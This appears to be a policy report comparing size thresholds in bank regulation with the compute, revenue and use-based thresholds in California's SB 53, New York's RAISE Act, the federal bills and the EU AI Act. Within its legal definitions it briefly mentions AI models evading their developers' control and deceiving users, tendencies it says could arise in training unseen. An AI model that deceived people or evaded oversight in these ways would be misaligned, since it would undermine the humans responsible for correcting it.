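These findings need some caution because the Fed has not released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history and clear the way for more deregulation. Bowman was indeed preparing to raise the size thresholds at the time, but that doesn't make the account of timid examiners wrong, and Barr's review had also found that supervisors did too little.

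The American Action Forum, a think tank, raises another objection to blaming the 2018 law. It accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but names inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises as the third cause. Those rises explain why the securities lost value, but they affected every bank, so they can't explain why Silicon Valley Bank was so exposed.

Known problems went uncorrected for a year because supervision was weak. The size threshold explains why liquidity disclosures were missing and why the first stress test was not scheduled until 2024. The managers' choices also mattered, since most other Category IV groups survived under the same rules. Barr and Bowman disagree mainly about whether the 2018 and 2019 changes also made supervisors more timid, and the published evidence does not settle that.

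### What banks do to stay below a line

Asset thresholds are objective and transparent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says, but a single cut-off can produce cliff effects. These effects are unusually easy to measure in banks because banks regularly file detailed accounts with regulators.

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from the sizes that banks chose, much as Garicano and colleagues did with French manufacturers. The more banks cluster just below a threshold, the higher the implied cost of the rules above it. Columbia Business School says the data came from 19 years of bank reports, from before and after the Act created its $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds.

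In a 2021 presentation of the study, Alvero and colleagues put the total cost for a $50 billion bank at 0.52% of annual profits, or $4.16 million a year, enough to employ 52 more compliance officers. They estimated that bank lending fell by only 0.065% and the output of firms that depend on bank loans by only 0.02%. The costs were substantial but much lower than most survey estimates, which suggests that lawmakers should discount what companies say a threshold will cost them. The study's method leaves out the benefit of fewer bank failures, so the figures don't show whether the rules were worth having.

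In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) used an event study, which infers investors' expectations from share prices around key announcements. The results implied that investors expected higher regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds. The researchers also found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher loan rates. Borrowers therefore bear part of the cost of the thresholds, although they gain nothing when a bank avoids the rules.

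A bank can also jump well past the $10 billion threshold by buying another bank. In *Bright Lines*, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew compared banks approaching $10 billion in assets after Dodd-Frank with similar banks before it. The banks in the later group were significantly more likely to buy another bank, and they paid more and chose bigger targets. This makes sense if much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion takes on the new duties for almost no extra income, while a merger that takes it to $14 billion spreads the same cost over many more loans. A threshold meant to spare small companies can therefore lead larger companies to buy some of them.

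There is less evidence for the higher thresholds because few banks are that large. The New York Fed (2016) found signs of avoidance at $10 billion but cited anecdotes about banks staying below $50 billion and $250 billion. A 2019 reform replaced one large set of duties at $50 billion with smaller additions at several sizes. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) used data from 2016 to 2023 and found that the new framework reduced bunching below the threshold.

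This is encouraging for anyone designing a stepped rule for AI developers. But the reform also removed duties from banks between $50 billion and $100 billion and eased them for larger banks, so it doesn't show how well steps work when the total burden stays the same. The reform also didn't end the crowding near the thresholds. Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted five regional banks within $50 billion of the $250 billion line and six just below $100 billion in early 2025.

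### Proposals to raise the lines again

The 2019 thresholds were still in force in early December 2026, but the Fed was preparing to raise them. The FDIC had moved in 2025 to raise and index several of its own dollar thresholds. In January 2026, Bowman suggested tying the Fed's thresholds to nominal GDP, which is economic output not adjusted for inflation. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that this would raise the $100 billion threshold to about $142 billion and move five banks out of Category III.

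By September, the Fed was considering raising the $700 billion threshold to about $960 billion and some of the $100 billion thresholds to about $150 billion. These figures come from a Reuters report that the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 summarised in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026). The changes would give U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist more room to grow before they reach the top threshold, while Western Alliance and Zions could pass $100 billion without taking on all the duties that now apply at that size. Only Congress can change certain requirements, including the stress tests for banks in the $100 billion tier.

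Bowman told Congress on December 1 that the proposal was still in development and would update fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The main reason for the updates is that inflation and economic growth push banks over a fixed threshold even if their relative size and risk stay the same. Some thresholds have not changed in four decades, which Bowman said hurts small banks most.

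Banks also say that crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fear of crossing it has held back mergers. 证券时报 reports that banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in ten years. Critics of consolidation reply that more mergers would reduce competition and increase systemic risk. The banks' cost figure may be right for the $100 billion threshold, but Alvero and colleagues' results are a reason to check it against banks' actual behavior.

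Indexing the thresholds would correct their drift but would not make assets a better measure of risk. Silicon Valley Bank's parent, which had $212 billion in assets, would still have been in the lowest large-bank category if the threshold had been $150 billion, but it would have entered that category later.

A fixed compute threshold for AI becomes outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross it, including some whose models are no longer exceptional. Better algorithms also let equally capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

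## Compute and revenue thresholds in California and New York

California and New York both set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators wrote both laws to prevent rare disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, rather than everyday failures in the systems that hospitals or landlords rely on.

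### How California arrived at two tiers

The first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 covered models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Legislators added the cost test late. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, critics had objected that compute would keep getting cheaper, so a threshold in FLOP alone would soon cover far more than frontier models.

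The bill would have required a developer to be able to shut its model down and to have an outside auditor check its compliance. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning in his veto message that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk environments or for critical decisions. That objection is an argument for a criticality test, but the law Newsom signed a year later doesn't contain one.

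That law, Senate Bill 53, came from the same senator, Scott Wiener, and is mostly about transparency. In early July 2025, the bill covered anyone who had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". In September, further amendments raised it to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It does not connect the $500 million to any level of risk or cost of compliance, so the figure looks like the result of bargaining.

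The September amendments also created a lower tier, so that developers under the revenue threshold kept some duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the two tiers as follows:

- **A frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
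- **A large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner.

### What each tier must do

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which both states define as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

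| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, nor about compliance with its own framework |
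| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers (California) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes, with a review every year |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes, by default every three months |
| File a disclosure statement and help pay for supervision (New York) | No | Yes |

The most demanding requirement is the framework, in which a large developer describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects the model's weights from theft and responds to incidents. Neither state sets a minimum standard for these practices. The developer writes its own rules and can be fined for breaking them, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one.

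The civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers, so the lower tier is weaker than it looks in the table. A smaller developer that never published its report would be breaking the law, but it isn't clear how either state would enforce the requirement.

### New York's law and the federal bills

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a threshold much like SB 1047's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the original test as 10²⁶ operations plus more than $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The amendments replaced the definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More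 Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word, but New York supervises developers more closely. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The office can also write rules to request more information.

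One federal bill would keep the compute threshold but change the measure of company size. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan kept the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. On July 23, the two introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that it keeps the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk defines a large frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers would need annual independent audits, and those in a still higher tier would have to hire government-licensed organisations for continuous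 assessment.

The bill would also let a new official in the Commerce Department "increase, by rule," the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The official could not use this power to cover dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold.

### The case for these thresholds

Supporters argue that a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if it has only one user. If a thief copies its weights, it could cause a disaster before the developer has sold anything, so they think a threshold based on customers would apply too late.

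Deployers can't do much about such risks either. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive people, for example, would probably arise during training, and that users would have little ability to detect it. Both state laws therefore cover developers that have started a training run, and require large developers to assess what their models might do inside the company before release.

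Compute fits this timing because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds at length, but they see a worse problem in thresholds based on dangerous capabilities, which a developer could avoid by not looking for those capabilities.

The thresholds also cover few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. That is few enough for a small public office to read each firm's safety framework carefully. The revenue threshold also keeps fixed compliance costs small relative to revenue. If a framework and its paperwork cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.4% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, compared with 20% for a start-up with $10 million.

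Many of the duties are familiar to the companies above both thresholds. The California legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. Anthropic, one of those developers, supported SB 53, arguing that competition might otherwise push companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. Anthropic had little to lose from a law that required what it already did, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives, because a voluntary practice is hard to keep up if rivals gain by dropping it.

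### Cliff effects and the revenue test

Cliff effects seem to be a fairly weak objection to the two state laws as they stand. A frontier developer is unlikely to stop training at 9.9×10²⁵ FLOP to avoid publishing a page of basic facts, and a company with $490 million in revenue is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid writing a framework. Heavier duties would give companies a stronger incentive to stay below a threshold. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block models. A developer might go to some trouble to avoid being subject to those.

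A company might be able to stay below the compute threshold without training less. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions about what counts as training compute. For example, developers often restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, and the lost work might or might not count. The same goes for compute used to generate synthetic training data. A company near the threshold would have reason to choose the answers that keep it below, and regulators would have to audit its training records to challenge those choices. SB 53 settles one of these questions by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but leaves most of the others open.

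A more serious weakness of the revenue test is that it misses well-funded laboratories with little or no revenue. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $5 billion, and it trains a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP before it has a product to sell. With no revenue, it would be in the lower tier in both states. It would have to publish the model's release date and intended uses, but not a risk assessment or a plan for protecting the weights. The FRONTIER Act's spending test suits such a laboratory better, but if PolicyRisk's summary is right, the bill also requires $50 million in revenue, so the laboratory would still not count as large.

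The revenue thresholds also lag a company's growth, because both states use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028. Silicon Valley Bank benefited from similar delays while it tripled in size.

Over-inclusion is less likely, because neither law applies to a big retailer unless it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Combining the compute and revenue tests thus avoids the problem that California's working group warned of in generic size thresholds.

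Some business groups quoted that warning against SB 53 anyway. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful and potentially risky models. Large technology companies may have self-interested reasons for wanting smaller rivals to carry the same burden. But the legislature conceded the main point in the law itself, declaring that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

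### How well compute predicts capability

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, gives enough detail to calculate the training compute. The model used 37 billion parameters to process each token, which is a word or part of a word, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard approximation allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

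The compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 was about one-thirtieth of the threshold in California and New York, and also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. It built its reasoning model R1 on V3 a month later. The California committee's September analysis lists R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, along with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

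Small models from large developers raise the same problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects within months.

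Two techniques help explain results like these. The first is to spend more compute when the model runs, which does not add to its training compute. A reasoning model usually does better the longer it works on a question, and a developer can also have dozens of small models work on parts of one task.

The second technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model gains some of the stronger model's ability without most of the training that produced it. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat o1-mini on several benchmarks. Both state laws count the compute that a developer uses to train and modify a model, but neither mentions the compute used to train the model that supplied the examples.

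These examples are from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading models have since grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold set in 2025. No official count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP exists to test this against. Developers don't have to state training compute in the reports they must publish with each model, and most keep it secret, so any current total is an outside estimate. New York's list will provide an official count of large frontier developers from 2027, but not of their models.

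A compute threshold therefore works better for identifying the leaders than for identifying every dangerous model. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 3.7×10²⁴ in 2029, close to what DeepSeek used for V3. If the ability is helping to make a pathogen, the 2029 model would be as dangerous as the 2026 one unless society had built better defences by then, but the law would cover only the 2026 model.

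California's procedure for updating its thresholds may not correct this. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the terms of a yearly review, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" and to "well-resourced" developers. Those instructions favour raising the thresholds as the leaders advance. The department might also propose criteria based on capabilities, according to the September analysis, but any change would need a new law.

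### The proposal to regulate the company

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that laws cover a company as a whole once it spends enough on advanced AI, and largely stop using models to decide who is covered. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as a company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on AI research and development aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical human or better. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on compute instead.

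One reason to base the threshold on the company rather than the model is that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. A second reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a capable autonomous model with a weaker one that has dangerous biological knowledge, creating a risk that neither poses alone.

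The third reason is that a law about models has to define when a model is new, which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain existing ones. A covered company could instead report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found at regular intervals, and report separately before any decision likely to add substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure elsewhere in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight.

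A high enough spending threshold would exempt small firms. According to the proposal, this would spare start-ups the cost, reduce the pressure towards market concentration and let regulators focus their limited expertise on a few companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a trick would be easy to notice. SB 53's affiliate rule similarly treats related companies as one when counting revenue. The second objection, under-inclusion, is harder to answer, because if dangerous capabilities spread to many cheaper models, a law for the biggest spenders will miss them. They reply that the leading companies would still need special rules, since the most advanced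 systems will have risks of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for the cheaper models. They suggest heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

A spending test would also create measurement problems, because someone would have to decide which salaries and data centre costs count as research on broadly capable models. A company near $1 billion could classify its costs to stay below the threshold. Accountants have long experience with such questions, though, and tax authorities already check research spending for other purposes. The proposal seems better than a revenue test at identifying a well-funded laboratory without customers, but no better than a compute threshold at identifying a capable model that was cheap to develop.

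SB 53 already partly regulates companies rather than individual models. Its compute threshold depends on a model, but the framework covers the company's internal governance, cybersecurity and internal use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step, and the FRONTIER Act's spending test would go further toward the company-based regulation they favor.

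### Deployers and dependence

These laws impose no obligations on organisations that only use AI. In both states, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to others, so a hospital that uses one is not deploying it in the legal sense. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concludes that the June federal draft's frontier-model requirements would not apply to most companies using AI in their daily operations.

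The thresholds also don't measure dependence, meaning how many users a model has, whether those users provide critical services, and how quickly they could switch to something else. The California committee warned in its September analysis that widespread reliance on a few frontier models could leave health care and finance open to systemic failure if one of those models has a flaw. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly compare widely used AI systems to large banks, but their sample threshold measures only what a developer spends.

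Company D easily meets both state thresholds. But if its model stopped working for a day and thousands of hospitals had to cancel appointments, the company would not have to report the failure as a critical safety incident, however many patients it affected. The definition covers only stolen weights and loss of control that cause injury or death, harm from the listed catastrophic risks, and certain deception by a model.

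The California and New York laws do not cover Company A, because it did not train the open-weight model that sets its ambulance priorities, and that model was trained with only 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The June federal draft would still have let states regulate how people use AI, so any duties for Company A would have to come from a law like Colorado's SB 189, which exempts much of health care.

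## The EU AI Act: compute, reach and type of use

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers deployers and critical uses as well as frontier models. It has a compute threshold for models, a list of sensitive uses that create duties for companies of any size, and easier procedures and lower fines for smaller companies. These tests apply separately. For example, Company A's model is below the compute threshold, but its ambulance software is on the list of sensitive uses.

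The Act calls both the developer of a model and the supplier of a finished AI system a "provider", but gives them different duties. Company A would normally have only a supplier's duties, because it built its system on someone else's model.

### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

A "general-purpose AI model" is roughly what California's working group calls a foundation model. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

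*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the Act has no revenue test. The well-funded laboratory without customers would have few duties in either state but the full set in the EU.

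A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. When it does so, the developer can argue that the model is an exception whose specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the model keeps its status if the Commission rejects the argument. A laboratory that used 2×10²⁵ FLOP on an inefficient method might succeed if test results showed that its model was no better than models trained with much less compute. Having few users would probably not be enough, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public safety as well as reach.

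The Act also defines a serious incident more broadly than the state laws do. The definition includes a malfunction that indirectly causes serious harm to someone's health. Company D might therefore have to report an outage that made hospitals cancel urgent treatment. Neither California nor New York would require that report.

### Naming a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this power as a complement to the threshold.

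Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, and numbers of business users and end users. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

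This figure is the closest the Act comes to a dependency threshold for models, but it is rough. It counts a florist and a hospital network as one user each and doesn't measure how easily either could switch to an alternative. It also works poorly for open-weight models, whose users needn't register. Passing 10,000 users creates a presumption only about the model's reach, so the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs with the most advanced ones.

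That last step could be difficult because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A developer with 12,000 business customers and an ordinary model could argue that its model poses no such risk, however many companies rely on it. The Commission could reply that Article 51 mentions equivalent *impact* as an alternative to equivalent capabilities. If it designated the model, the EU's courts might have to choose between these readings.

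There is no clear evidence that the Commission has used this power. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced that enforcement against model developers would begin on August 2, names no designated model. The scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting, so it had little time to send an alert. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually make any designation visible.

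In its answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it is designated. This suggests that the Commission might designate small models with unusual abilities at least as readily as ordinary models with many customers.

### Duties that depend on use

A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, regardless of compute. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing, sorting emergency calls or running critical infrastructure.

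The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. The deployer has duties too:

- follow the supplier's instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and report serious incidents;
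- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them under Annex III.

These duties apply regardless of headcount, so a clinic with 12 employees has the same duties as a hospital group with 12,000. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using most Annex III systems. Banks and insurers must do the same before using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Colorado's 2024 Act would have excused many small deployers from a comparable assessment.

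Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and either performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares material for an assessment. A program that puts job applications into folders by date might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not, because the exceptions never apply to profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* says that the draft guidelines also exclude complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions from these exceptions. That should make it harder for a supplier to avoid high-risk classification by splitting a ranking tool into several "preparatory" ones.

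The supplier initially decides whether an exception applies, much as employers in New York City decide whether the hiring law covers their software. But it must write down its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database, so authorities know which suppliers have claimed an exception. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the supplier's grounds from these entries, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

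### What counts as a safety component

The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A component can qualify because it has a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines add a third condition, that the deployer must be a "critical entity" designated by a national government under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A program that sets the chlorine dose at a town's only water plant would be high-risk if the government had designated the plant's operator but not otherwise, even though an error could poison people in either case.

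This condition brings dependency into the Act indirectly. Under the directive, governments consider how many people use a service, how far other sectors depend on it, and whether there are alternatives. But they assess the operator, not the AI supplier, whose product might be running at 200 plants that are each too small to be designated.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow the entry is.

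| Service | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Fire alarm control | Predicting network load |
| Roads | Adjusting traffic lights; detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing signals |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflow that affects drinking water | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting pipeline maintenance needs |
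| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand or imbalances; warning of outages; cybersecurity monitoring |

The Commission often excludes a system because the service could run safely without it. For example, it excludes software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage because the software is only one of several precautions. That judgement may be right when the operator installs the software. But if the software works well for five years, the operator may cut the staff who used to watch for the same signs. The Commission doesn't specify in this example when anyone should check again whether the service could run safely without the software.

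Excluding systems that forecast grid imbalances is harder to defend. The European Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead grid operators and market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still excludes these systems because it sees no "direct link" between them and potential harm. Under the amended Act, a system qualifies as a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety". A long power cut can do that, so a court might find the example too lenient. The guidelines were still a draft when enforcement against model developers began in August.

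### What a company's size changes

In 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the AI part on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has applied since July 27. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows its changes to the Act's text.

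The original Act eased procedures for small and medium-sized companies, which EU law defines as those with fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The Omnibus extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps". Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet within a set limit.

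| Rule for suppliers of high-risk systems | Small or medium-sized company | Small mid-cap | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for the system | Full | Full | Full |
| Technical documentation | Simplified form | Simplified form (new) | Full |
| Quality management | Some elements simplified, if the company has no partner or linked companies (previously only for firms with fewer than 10 staff) | In proportion to size | In proportion to size |
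| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower | The same (new) | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

Small companies also pay lower fees for safety assessments and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a system under an authority's supervision. The relief mainly reduces paperwork, where fixed costs are highest. A 12-person supplier can use a shorter form to describe how it tested its ambulance software, but its size doesn't reduce the amount of testing required.

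The Omnibus extended the relief partly because companies that outgrew the old limits suddenly faced the rules for large ones. The extension made the jump in maximum fines smaller but didn't remove it. Under the old rule, the maximum for a company with €50 million in turnover rose from €1.5 million to €15 million when it lost its status as a medium-sized company. Now the maximum for a company with €150 million in turnover rises from €4.5 million to €15 million when it stops being a mid-cap. A limit at €500 million in turnover would have removed the jump, because 3% of that is €15 million. The lower maximum for mid-caps doesn't apply to fines for prohibited practices.

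The Act originally required suppliers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The amended version only requires them to support the development of that knowledge. The European Union justified this change partly by the burden on smaller companies, but it relaxed the duty for large ones too. Colorado's legislature had similarly removed its heaviest duties for all deployers.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If Company A sells its software to one hospital in November 2027, it can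 sell the same version to 39 more in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Dependence on an old system could therefore grow a great deal without adding any duties, although systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030.

### The argument for a wider idea of systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act looks for systemic risk in the wrong place. A compute threshold may miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that few organisations have integrated into their work. In finance, systemic risk depends on how institutions interact, so a modest firm can matter because of its connections. By analogy, Hacker and colleagues want regulators to judge AI by four criteria:

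- the scale and scope of the expected damage;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harm to individuals, such as a general loss of trust in evidence;
- whether the harm is potentially irreversible;
- complexity, especially connections through which one failure can spread.

They then describe four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The Act and related laws already cover parts of every level except the second.

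| Level | Example from Hacker and colleagues | EU rules that may already apply |
|---|---|---|
| One widely used model | The same biased model affects hiring, lending and content moderation | The compute threshold for the model; Annex III for hiring and lending |
| Several models that fail together | Financial institutions use models trained on similar data and all react to stress in the same way | None in the AI Act that assesses the models as a group |
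| A model built into a platform | Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, produced intimate images of people without their consent | The Digital Services Act; an AI Act ban on such systems from December 2, 2026 |
| A model built into an institution | Policing software directs more patrols to areas that past bias singled out | Annex III for policing |

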